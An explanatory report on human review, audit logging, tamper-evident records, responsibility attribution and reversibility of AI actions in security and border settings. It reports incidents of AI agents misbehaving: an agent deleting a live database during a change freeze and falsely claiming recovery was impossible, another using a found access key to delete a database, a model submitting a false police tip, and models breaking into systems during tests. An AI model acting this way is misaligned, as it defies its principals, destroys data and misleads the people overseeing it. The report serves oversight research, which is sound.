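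Human review sometimes catches mistakes. The Parliament Magazine mentions drivers who took over when their autonomous car was getting into danger, and child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. A driver can see the road without the car's help, and a welfare worker may know things about a family that are not in the data. These two cases fit the idea that independent information matters most, but they don't prove it.

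### Can a duty to review make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggested otherwise. He argued that the policies also do harm, because they give governments a false sense of security about faulty or controversial algorithms and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the results.

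Suppose an agency would normally reject a system with a 10% error rate, but buys one because the vendor promises human review. The agency expects reviewers to catch 90% of the mistakes, which would leave 1% of decisions wrong. If they catch only 30%, 7% are wrong. Without the promise of review, the agency would have kept its old procedure, which might have been better. But if it would have bought the system anyway, even this poor review has reduced the error rate from 10% to 7%. Green's argument therefore depends on whether review persuades agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise reject, which probably varies a lot and is hard to establish from outside. Assurances like Cooper's support Green's concern, because they are offered in response to a worry about AI but include no figures on how well people check the targets.

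One reply is that agencies can design review well and test it. During the debate on the AI Act, ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, recommended testing human oversight and argued that nobody should rely on it if the tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse. This is a good answer to the claim that review cannot work, but it does not justify the many rules that require a reviewer without requiring a test.

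Green's proposal is similar to ZEW's. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and he wants the public to review and approve both before the agency adopts the system. Public approval is the hardest part to apply to security, because an agency may have good reasons to keep a targeting system's weaknesses secret. It could still show the test results to inspectors with security clearances.

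### The hearing of 16 September 2026

At a congressional hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in September, witnesses raised similar doubts about military AI, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

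Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, who had also worried earlier in the year that approving targets could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output. The arithmetic supports this concern for targets that a system finds during fast fighting, but less strongly for sites that staff have had months to examine.

In July, before the hearing, three members of Congress from both parties introduced a stricter check, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would require human oversight or approval for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, and would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI.

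Requiring reviewers to check a recommendation against existing records would help if a model had misread an image. It might not have saved the school in Minab, because the false entry was in an ordinary database and would have matched Maven's recommendation. A stronger rule would require reviewers to consult evidence the system had not used, such as a new satellite image or a search for the building's current name.

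### Designing and testing review

An agency can make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's output. Kahn and colleagues cite research that the most effective designs encourage people to question a system's output and verify it independently. The border officer would read the traveller's file and write down whether he would admit her before seeing the score.

The officer might guess the score anyway if he received only flagged files. The agency could mix in files that the software had passed, without telling him which were which. If he refused travellers from both groups equally often, his judgments would have little in common with the software's, and someone would need to find out which was at fault. This takes time, since he has to read more files and read them properly. These steps also do not remove automation bias. In both aircraft experiments, people gave their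 own answer before seeing the advice, and some still switched to the advice when it was wrong. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they do not show how much an independent first answer helps.

A supervisor can measure review more directly by planting cases with known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. If reviewers reject 60 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%, give or take 10 percentage points.

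Seeding may also keep people alert. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day, from a system that is wrong once in 1,000, meets a real mistake about once every 20 working days. Seeding one error in every 50 cases would add one a day. The seeded errors have to resemble real ones. If supervisors plant only obvious mistakes, such as a hospital with a red cross on its roof marked as a target, the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate for real errors. Supervisors must also remove every planted case before anyone acts on it. At a border, they can use invented travellers. In a war, a planted target that isn't removed could get people killed, so such tests are much safer in exercises, even if exercises cannot fully reproduce the pressure of combat.

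The easiest measure is to publish override rates, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. The software can count rejections automatically, and an enemy would learn very little from a yearly total. A rate near zero over many thousands of cases is a warning sign unless the system is almost perfect. Other rates are hard to interpret. If reviewers reject 5% of recommendations from a system that is wrong 5% of the time, they may have caught every mistake or rejected only correct recommendations. An agency could also make its rate look better by telling staff to reject more.

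The override rate can be misleading on its own. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants went against the AI in 45% of cases, which would look like vigilant review in an annual report, but they did so just as often when the AI was fair as when it discriminated. An inspector who also had the results of seeded tests could see that the reviewers were not telling good advice from bad.

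## What must a log contain to reconstruct a decision?

The border agency in the invented case kept the traveller's score but not the data behind it. A log, an automatic record of what a system and its users did, can prevent this loss if it includes that data. *Auditable Agents* sets out five conditions a log must meet before an investigator can reach a defensible verdict. The paper is about AI agents, which act through other software, for example by querying databases or sending messages, but its conditions apply equally to a risk score that an officer confirms.

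| Condition | Investigator's question | What the border log would need |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | The file sent to the model, the model's version and settings, and the score |
| Coverage of the whole process | In what context? | Failed attempts, earlier scores, warnings and approvals |
| Checkable rules | Did the decision comply? | Every fact that the agency's rules depend on |
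| Attribution | Who was responsible? | The source of each piece of data, the software that used it, and the officer |
| Integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Protection against undetected changes |

A log can record every action and still omit most of the details an investigator needs. If an investigator needs five details about each of ten actions, and the log contains only one of them, the time, then it covers 100% of the actions but only 20% of the details. *Auditable Agents* therefore measures coverage of actions and coverage of details separately.

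The second condition matters because the final action may look innocent on its own. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the email and gets a person's approval. If the log omits the blocked attempt, an investigator cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or evaded them. A border officer might also run the software three times and get scores of 62, 71 and 87. If the log keeps only the last score, an investigator won't know to ask why he reran it. A log that shows no failed attempts is also ambiguous, because there may have been none or the software may not have recorded them.

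Attribution tends to fail where one system hands work to another. For example, one agent may give a job to a second, which picks an outside add-on that fetches private data. Logs often record the program that carried out the last step but not the agent that started the job.

The paper gives reasons for having exactly five conditions but no formal proof that they are enough. It also lets each organisation decide how complete a log must be and gives no guidance on choosing that standard, so an agency could choose a low one and call a poor log auditable.

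### One missing field

Suppose the agency requires a second officer to approve any refusal based on a name match. An inspector who checks the log might find that the agency complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log has too little information to tell. If the log has no field for a second approval, the inspector can only reach the third finding, because there is no way to tell whether nobody approved the refusal or nobody recorded the approval.

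*Auditable Agents* states the general result that an investigator can determine from a log whether the agency complied with a rule only if all the relevant entries together supply every fact the rule requires. If even one of those facts cannot be recovered, compliance is undecidable from the log, and adding more entries in the same format will not change that.

The result follows almost directly from the definitions, as the paper acknowledges, and it depends on what counts as a required fact. If a rule requires two approvals and the log shows that the first officer refused, the inspector can find a violation without knowing whether the second approved. Even so, the agency has to go through its rules before it designs the log, because nobody can later add a fact that the software never captured.

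The method works only for rules that a computer could check. A log with the right fields could show whether the commanders who reportedly bypassed alerts before the Minab strike had the authority to do so, but people would still have to judge whether bypassing the alerts was reasonable.

### What the measurements prove

*Auditable Agents* supports its argument with three sets of measurements, all made with tools that its own researchers had developed.

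A scan of the code of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them as critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. These findings are security weaknesses, not missing log entries. The paper infers that a system with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect. The raw count also needs caution, because only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned the agent system OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, it automatically classed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms. All six projects are open source, so the scan is not evidence about military or border software.

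The second measurement is of speed. A program called Aegis intercepts each action before an agent carries it out, checks it against the rules and writes a signed record. This delayed actions by a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 actions, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so an agency cannot credibly claim that logging would slow such a system down much. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. Even if those 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6% under the 3/*n* rule. Aegis records which program acted, but not the full chain of people and agents behind the action.

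In the third set of experiments, there were no logs. Groups of four to six agents wrote text together, and each agent's word choices carried a hidden statistical signal. Someone with the key could attribute about 82–87% of the tokens to the right agent. When the experimenters removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution at the level of whole agents fell to 21–24%. Other methods managed at most about 4%, but even 21–24% is too low to justify blaming anyone. The method also works only if the agents put the signals into their text as they wrote it, and it cannot detect a broken rule or a forged record. It would not have helped the traveller, because a bare score of 87 has no text to carry a signal.

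No experiment tested all five conditions on one working system. There is good evidence that detailed, protected logging is fast enough, but the evidence on how well an investigator could use the logs is much weaker.

### Detecting a later edit

An investigator can detect later changes or deletions in a tamper-evident log. Usually, each entry has a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash.

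In a toy version, the starting fingerprint is 100. For each new entry, the system multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | What the log records | Number | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agency's database matches the traveller to suspect 25 | 25 | 725 |
| 2 | Model version 4.2 returns a score of 87 | 87 | 162 |
| 3 | The officer has the file open for 61 seconds | 61 | 195 |
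| 4 | The officer decides (1 for refuse, 0 for admit) | 1 | 366 |

Six weeks later, someone at the agency changes 61 seconds to 601 to make the review look more careful. An inspector recalculates the third fingerprint and gets 162 × 7 + 601 = 1,735. The last three digits, 735, do not match the 195 in the log. The forger can replace the 195 with 735, but then the fourth fingerprint should be 146, not 366. If the forger changes that too, the whole log is consistent again.

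The inspector can still catch the forgery if someone outside the agency received the number 366 on the day of the decision. Linking the entries is not enough if one organisation controls the entire log, so the agency could send the latest fingerprint to a court or an inspectorate every hour, without sending the entries. A digital signature added six weeks later would protect whatever the log contained by then, including any forgery.

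The toy calculation is easy to defeat, because a forger who wrote 1,061 seconds would get 195 again. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

But suppose the first entry was wrong, and the traveller only has a name similar to suspect 25's. The software logged the false match before it calculated any fingerprints, so 725 is the correct fingerprint for that entry. All four entries pass every check, as they would if an official had lied. A tamper-evident log would likewise have preserved the false database entry behind the Minab strike. Signatures help a little because they identify who vouched for the false entry.

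### Dividing responsibility

Even a trustworthy log leaves the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many parties contribute to an outcome. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for factories and warehouses where AI models command fleets of robots. The system combines signed records with a calculation of who caused what.

Each message in their system contains its author, its content, the earlier messages that prompted it, the effect it should have, and the author's signature. Ordinary logs usually lack the links to earlier messages and the intended effect. At regular intervals, a recorder combines the fingerprints of all new messages into a single one, signs it and links it to the last. After an accident, Audita does three things:

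1. It discards commands that never took effect or whose effects played no part in the harm.
2. It looks for the smallest set of remaining commands whose removal would have prevented the harm. Each command in the set gets a grade of 1 ÷ (*x* + *w*), where *x* is the number of commands in the set and *w* is the number of other commands that the test has to hold fixed.
3. It reruns the events without those commands, and reports them as a cause only if the harm becomes less likely by at least a chosen margin.

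Suppose two AI agents defend a hospital's network. A vital computer is connected through two switches in a row, and turning off either one cuts the connection. Both agents mistake the computer's traffic for an attack. Agent A turns off the first switch and agent B turns off the second.

| Commands removed | Is the computer cut off? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Only A's | Yes |
| Only B's | Yes |
| Both | No |

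By a simple test, a command caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. By that test neither agent caused the harm here, although together they clearly did. Audita has to remove two commands to prevent the harm and doesn't need to hold any others fixed, so each command gets a score of 1 ÷ (2 + 0), or one half.

Now suppose that B's switch was locked for maintenance and ignored the command. The two agents' messages could be identical to those in the first case, but Audita discards B's command because it had no effect, and A's gets a grade of 1. An investigator who read only the messages could not distinguish the two cases, so the log also has to record what each switch did.

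The grades are not shares of the blame. If the computer had two separate connections and each agent cut one, removing either command would have kept the computer online, so both commands would get a grade of 1.

Audita separately checks whether each participant broke a rule, so an officer who followed every instruction may have a grade of 1 and no violation. This protects people who did their job properly but makes the result depend heavily on the rules. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the rules, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. An agency that lets officers approve targets after 20 seconds would find very few of them at fault.

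Better records cannot remove this problem entirely, because someone can follow every rule and still cause harm through an honest mistake. Du and Chen prove that when this is possible, no test based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose wrong answer caused harm.

### How well Audita works

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a group of language models solving school maths problems together. They planted mistakes and measured how far each method's division of responsibility was from the true one, where zero is perfect. A language model asked to name the model at fault had an error of 0.589. The best rival method, Shapley values (the same idea as SHAP), had 0.223, and Audita had 0.159 without seeing the correct answers. In 138 of 145 failures, the model that made the mistake shared responsibility with the one that should have caught it while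 combining the answers, so a method that names only one model will miss the other.

The comparison favours Audita, because Du and Chen defined true responsibility with the same kind of grades and rules that Audita uses. Without its check for broken rules, Audita's error rose to 0.408, no better than a simple method that tests one command at a time. Shapley values did better than Audita on the smallest model.

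The second test used simulated robot accidents, with patterns based mostly on 42 public accident records. Audita made no errors on any of the five main patterns. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed nobody, whereas the language models always named someone, even when the instructions offered "none" as an answer. The language models' failure is a serious warning for any agency that plans to have a chatbot read its logs and find the culprit. Audita's perfect scores are weaker evidence, because Du and Chen built both the simulation and the method. The pattern with two causes that were each sufficient came from legal and philosophical writing, and none of the 42 real accidents involved it.

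When Du and Chen added forged messages to an unsigned copy of the log, the analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials. Audita rejected every forged message added to the signed log, so the forgeries had no effect.

These results depend on three assumptions, and each is doubtful for security decisions:

- Investigators can rerun the system exactly. Companies that run closed models for many customers rarely allow this.
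- All influence passes through the recorded messages. A commander can instead telephone an analyst. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not assign too much to anyone.
- Nobody steals the keys used for signing. An intelligence service attacking a rival's targeting system would certainly try.

Computing time is another limit. An analysis took 0.92 seconds with 8 commands that might have contributed to the harm, and 62.1 seconds with 14. The time roughly doubles with each extra command, so 24 would take nearly 18 hours. An inquiry into one strike could wait that long, but 40 commands would take far too long without a faster method.

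### Rerunning the decision

Many investigators will have a log but no way to repeat the events. Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita on 184 existing logs of this kind. It identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41–51% for language models given the same logs, so Audita no longer had an advantage.

The output of a closed model that runs on its provider's servers is hard to reproduce exactly. The provider may have replaced the model or changed its settings. Many models generate text partly at random, and the user may have no control over the random numbers. Even without deliberate randomness, the output can depend on other customers' requests, because servers process many requests together. This changes the order in which they add numbers, which can change the result because computers round after each addition.

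Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 it gets 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 and then adds the result to 1,000, it gets 1,001. Differences this small rarely matter, but when two words are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which word the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too. To get exact repeats, Du and Chen had to use models they could download, fix every setting, and run one request at a time on an otherwise idle server.

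The agency does not need an exact rerun to know what the model recommended, as long as the log contains the full output. It needs reruns to find out why, and statistical ones can answer part of that question. To compare *n* runs of the original file with *n* runs that leave out one detail, Du and Chen subtract an allowance for chance from the difference between the two results:

2 × √(ln(4/α) ÷ 2*n*)

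Here α is the accepted risk of a false finding. In the earlier example, 27 of 30 runs with the name match ended in refusal, against 2 of 30 without it, a difference of 83 percentage points. With α at 5%, the allowance is 54 points, so the investigator can be 95% confident that the match raised the chance of refusal by at least 29 points. Weaker influences take far more runs to detect. If the observed difference were only 10 points, the investigator would need almost 900 runs of each version to rule out chance by this cautious method.

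These figures describe the model that the investigator tested. If the provider has updated the model since the decision, even precise results may not apply to the version that made it. Du and Chen therefore measure how often the rerun system repeats the logged actions. A low match rate suggests that the system has changed, but a high rate does not prove that it is the same.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

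On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test that required it to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the page's form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

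The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover what had happened.

Once the police knew what to look for, they found the tip in the website's records. It carried a spam label, which had luckily kept it from being forwarded to detectives. Anthropic must have had records too, since it could later identify the model and the task. Two organisations therefore held evidence of the false tip all summer, but nobody had examined it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

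A company that runs models constantly has a huge number of logs to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts it had overlooked that also involved internet access, and these included a fourth incident, from January.

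Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed more than 150,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work, to review what Claude did.

AI is probably the only practical way to read logs on this scale. But a search can miss whatever its first scan does not look for, and a model that reviews another model's actions may miss the same things. A security agency could reduce the workload by deciding in advance which events a person must review, such as a dismissed alert or a refusal based only on a name match. It could also plant false entries to check whether anyone notices, as it would to test reviewers.

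### What logging costs

The cost of storage is a weak reason for keeping poor records. Audita's signed messages take up 393 bytes each. At four messages per traveller, an agency that screens 50 million people a year would need about 79 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Those messages contain only short commands, but if the agency also kept 5 megabytes of documents and images per traveller, it would need 250 terabytes, which a national border agency could still afford. Keeping an old model is also cheap, since one with 400 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Continuous drone video would cost far more to store, and an armed force might reasonably keep only the parts that influenced a decision.

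Privacy is a much stronger objection to detailed logging. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where thirty experts saw a paradox in tracing errors. Detailed logs help people hold a system to account, but they can also be a form of surveillance, and others with access may use them for new purposes. A record of 50 million journeys, kept so that a few travellers can challenge a refusal, would be very attractive to police forces and intelligence agencies.

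Jenkins and colleagues suggest giving each person access only to the records they need, and setting different retention rules for routine data and for evidence that a regulator might need. The agency could delete the files of admitted travellers quickly and keep the files of refused travellers until the deadline for complaints has passed. But it would then lose evidence about dangerous people it let through and about whether it treated similar travellers alike. Keeping a small random sample of admitted travellers' files would preserve some of this evidence and intrude less on privacy than keeping them all.

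Personal data can be deleted without breaking the chain of fingerprints. In Audita's design, the chain covers only the files' fingerprints, while the files are encrypted and stored elsewhere. Destroying the encryption key makes a file unreadable. Investigators can still verify that the file existed, but they can no longer use it to reconstruct the decision.

The same separation would let an air force give an outside court the fingerprints of its targeting log while keeping the contents classified. In a dispute, an inspector with a security clearance could read the entries and confirm that nobody had changed them. However, an outsider can sometimes guess a short entry. In the toy log, anyone who knows that the third fingerprint is 195 can work out that the fourth will be 366 for a refusal and 365 for an admission. Designers prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry. The air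 force would also want to send one fingerprint per hour, not one per strike, to hide how many strikes it was making.

A good log is also a valuable target because it may contain suspects' names, informants' reports and the threshold for a refusal, which a hostile group could use to avoid detection. Splitting the log between several organisations makes it harder to steal all at once, but Jenkins and colleagues note that someone else may then control the records that the people responsible for oversight need.

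Other attackers may want to destroy the log. In Audita, the fingerprints show that an entry is missing and who wrote it, and the result becomes a range. If someone deletes B's command from the hospital network's log, A's grade changes from exactly one half to somewhere between one half and 1, since A may have acted alone. The attacker makes responsibility less certain but does not clear anyone. This protection begins only when the recorder seals a batch of messages. If it does so every hour, an insider has up to an hour to remove an entry without leaving a trace, unless other organisations receive a copy of each entry as the system writes it.

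## Can irreversible actions be delayed, limited or undone?

A complete log can show why a system wiped a server, but it cannot restore the data. To prevent permanent harm, an agency has to choose a milder action, delay the system's action, or keep a way to reverse it. How well each of these measures works depends on the action.

### A scale of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes. Some actions have no effect outside the agent. An action is restorable if the system has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. It is compensable if a further step can produce an acceptable substitute at a known, limited cost. Actions that are hard to recover from need another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Irreversible actions include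 disclosing a secret, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that agents should ask before each hard-to-recover action and never take an irreversible one on their own.

Security actions fit this scale roughly as follows:

| Action | How to undo it | What stays lost | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a file | Put it back | Work that needed the file in the meantime | Restorable |
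| Disconnect a computer | Reconnect it | The service it would have provided | Hard to recover |
| Revoke credentials | Check each user and issue new ones | Hours or days of access | Hard to recover |
| Wipe a machine | Restore a backup, if one exists | Anything nobody had copied | Irreversible without a backup |
| Fire a weapon at people | Impossible | Lives | Irreversible |

The middle rows are open to dispute. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for automated network defence, treats cutting off a user's live session as reversible, whereas Waghmare and Sufi class all changes to access and availability as "hard to recover". Both positions are reasonable, because a defender can reverse the command in seconds but can't recover the lost time. Even if a hospital reconnects its records server after ten minutes, a doctor may already have treated a patient without seeing a recorded allergy.

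Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings of how hard it is to undo the actions of 536 software tools, and Sufi then rated 148 of the tools with an AI's help. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft, while 67 rated the actions as harder to undo. His review was not independent, so it doesn't show which ratings are right, but the disagreement suggests that an agency should test whether it can undo an action instead of relying on a list of ratings.

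### The deleted database

Being able to undo an action can matter more than the instructions a system received. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) illustrates this with an AI agent that deleted a company's live database during a declared freeze on changes. Ghanem, citing Fortune (2025), writes that the data came back from "a platform snapshot", but Fortune reports only that the customer, Jason Lemkin, recovered it "manually".

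In its own account, Lemkin's company, SaaStr, said it had spent nine days building an app with an agent from the software platform Replit. At the time, Replit used one database for both development and live data. SaaStr repeatedly told the agent to make no changes, including eleven times in capital letters, but the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles. It then claimed that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that recovery was impossible.

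That was false. Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* quotes Lemkin as writing that the rollback did work. Neon, which supplied databases for Replit's apps, says it typically kept up to seven days of changes and could rewind a database to any point in that period. So Ghanem seems to be right about the snapshot, and "manually" probably means that Lemkin started the rollback himself.

The agent was writing software, but a network-defense agent that can delete data could do the same damage. Lemkin got his data back because the platform kept a history that the agent had not destroyed. If he had believed the agent and waited too long, that history could have expired. Replit later separated development databases from live ones and improved its rollback system.

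### Ways to limit a mistake

A defender can often hold off a threat temporarily with a milder action, such as disconnecting an infected computer instead of wiping it. Ghanem would let software block a suspicious source without human approval if the block expires automatically, so that a mistaken block ends even if nobody notices it. A border officer could interview a flagged traveller before the flight instead of refusing her on the basis of a score. Weapons have fewer substitutes, though a commander can often keep watching a building instead of bombing it.

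If the agency relies on rollback, it should rehearse the process, because restoring an old copy can destroy newer work. A hospital that restored its 9:00 records at 9:30 could lose every prescription entered in between. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the person's work in all four versions of the test. A program that compared versions of the file removed only the agent's edit, but it left the file unchanged when both edits had changed the same line.

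Many systems can't roll back changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes rollback as the rarest capability it examined, and undoing outside effects such as payments as rarer still. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy before every destructive action but acknowledges that this may not help once an email has been sent. SENTINEL-RL's design requires the agent to write a reversal script for each action and try the action first on a simulated copy of the network, which could reveal, for example, that it would disconnect the only server that translates internet names into addresses.

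A waiting period gives people time to notice a mistake, but only if every route to the action includes it. In April 2026 an AI agent found an access key on a customer's computer and used it to delete a live database hosted by the cloud company Railway. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deletions through Railway's website waited 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same delay to the interface. The customer still had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A border agency could create a similar delay by scoring travellers when they book, although someone flying to a dying parent may book on the day of the flight.

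Requiring two people to approve an action helps most when they have different information, because two people who see the same false file may both accept it. It also makes a timely response less likely. If each approver answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, both answer in time only 81% of the time. The agency has to decide what happens in the other 19% of cases. Waiting is the better default for wiping a server, while a temporary block could go ahead unless someone vetoes it.

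Capping the number of actions a system can take limits the harm from a single fault. Suppose software wrongly concludes that criminals have stolen 40,000 employees' passwords. If it may lock only 50 accounts before a person checks, 50 people lose access instead of 40,000. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) sets similar limits in a simulator, allowing 50 restorations of machines and 10 responses without clear evidence of an attack. These are test values, and a real attack could exhaust them, so someone has to be available to raise the limit. An air force could also cap its targets at the number its staff can check.

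A system also needs a safe state to fall back to when it loses information or an operator stops it. A weapon can usually hold its fire. If network defence software shut down completely, an attacker would be free to continue, so it may be safer for the software to keep sending alerts but lose the power to act.

### SecODD

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, October 2026) combines most of these measures in a framework for autonomous cyber defence. The name comes from the "operational design domain" of self-driving cars, the conditions in which a car may drive itself. An organisation would specify which systems its software may act on, when it may act, how sensitive the data involved may be, and which responses it may use. In the paper's example, the software may isolate computers that run no live services, but it needs two approvals to isolate customer-facing ones. It may not revoke credentials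 across the whole organisation.

The organisation's obligations grow with what the software may do:

| Tier | What the software may do | What the organisation must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advisory | Rank alerts and propose responses | Ordinary AI governance |
| 2. Reversible | Contain a threat if it can reverse the action within a set time | Risk assessment, human override, logs, rollback and safety updates |
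| 3. High-impact | Revoke credentials or quarantine data, for example | All the framework's due-care conditions, formal authorisation, independent validation, financial cover and incident reports |

Four engineering requirements make these obligations checkable:

1. The software writes to a tamper-evident log that it cannot alter.
2. A qualified person can understand an action and override it within a set time. Tier 3 actions that affect identities, customer-facing systems or several organisations need two approvals.
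3. Every reversible action has a rehearsed rollback, and every high-impact action has a documented fallback. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the software loses its authority until it passes a new test.
4. An operator can halt the software through at least two independent channels, and halting it reduces its powers.

Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two invented failures. In the first, software detects a server renaming large numbers of files, flags it as possible ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was part of an approved migration, and the isolation disrupts a service for customers. The logs, override and rollback all pass the audit, but the organisation had not given the software information about the migration. Kang and colleagues propose that the software only give advice when such information is missing, and that it require two independent signs of ransomware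 before acting.

In the second case, a server's clock drifts after maintenance and employees' one-time login codes stop working. The software mistakes the failed logins for an attack and revokes everyone's credentials. The audit again shows that people became involved only after the credentials were revoked. Kang and colleagues would require approval from both the security supervisor and the manager of the accounts. They also suggest milder responses, such as limiting login attempts or asking for extra proof of identity.

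They propose a score for how strongly the evidence points to the organisation using the software:

*L* = α × *outside* + β × (1 − *P*) + γ × *breach*

*Outside* is 1 if the action was outside the authorised domain, and *breach* is 1 if the organisation failed a due-care condition. Each is otherwise 0. *P* is the chance that a qualified person could have overridden the action in time. Policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. If all three weights are 1, an unauthorised action with a 90% chance of override and no breach scores 1.1. The score guides an inquiry and does not set damages.

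SecODD is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested it in a working security centre. Kang and colleagues say their audit results are illustrations based on the two scenarios' assumptions. The details also need work. An audit passes the evidence check if 95% of the required items are available, so it could pass with one item in twenty missing, even if that item was the file behind the decision. The human control check passes if people usually respond fast enough and any required approvals are on record, but this does not show that they noticed mistakes. How an action is classified decides whether the strictest conditions apply, and the first scenario treats freezing an account used by a critical server as reversible, although the framework elsewhere gives this as an example of a high-impact action.

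### When it pays to act at once

Let *p* be the chance that a threat is real, *D* the harm that a delay would allow if it is, and *W* the harm of a wrongful action. Acting at once pays only if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* > *W* ÷ (*D* + *W*)

Suppose software flags a possible attack on a hospital's records server, and a person needs half an hour to check. If the attack is real, waiting allows $100,000 of damage. Wiping the server by mistake costs $400,000 because the newest records have no backup. Wiping it immediately is better than waiting only if the chance of a real attack is above 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 80%.

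Now suppose the software can disconnect the server instead. This prevents 80% of the damage from a real attack and costs $10,000 if the alarm is false. Disconnecting beats waiting whenever *p* is above 10 ÷ (80 + 10), or about 11%. The expected harm of each choice is:

| Chance the attack is real | Wait for the check | Wipe at once | Disconnect, then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | $360,000 | $11,000 |
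| 30% | $30,000 | $280,000 | $13,000 |
| 60% | $60,000 | $160,000 | $16,000 |
| 90% | $90,000 | $40,000 | $19,000 |
| 97% | $97,000 | $12,000 | $19,700 |

If the hospital can disconnect the server instead, it would need to be about 95% sure of an attack before wiping it, rather than 80%. The threshold would be even higher if the calculation included the records that the hospital would lose by wiping a server that really was under attack.

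In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a similar choice on a network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment took 8.9 minutes but stopped only 17 attacks, and 2 of its 16 actions a day were wrongful. With 14 correct actions for every 2 wrongful ones, acting automatically is worthwhile if a wrongful action does less than seven times the harm that the delay would allow. That is probably true of disconnecting a laptop, but less often of wiping a database.

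The hardest number to obtain is *p*. Canale warns that the scores in this kind of system rank alerts and are not probabilities, so the traveller's 87 out of 100 does not mean there was an 87% chance that she was dangerous. In the earlier example of a million travellers, only about 9% of flagged people were dangerous. At that rate, refusing someone at once is justified only if letting a dangerous person board does at least about ten times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. A terrorist attack could easily be that harmful, so on this calculation alone she would still have been refused. An interview before boarding might have allowed her to travel, delaying her by perhaps an hour.

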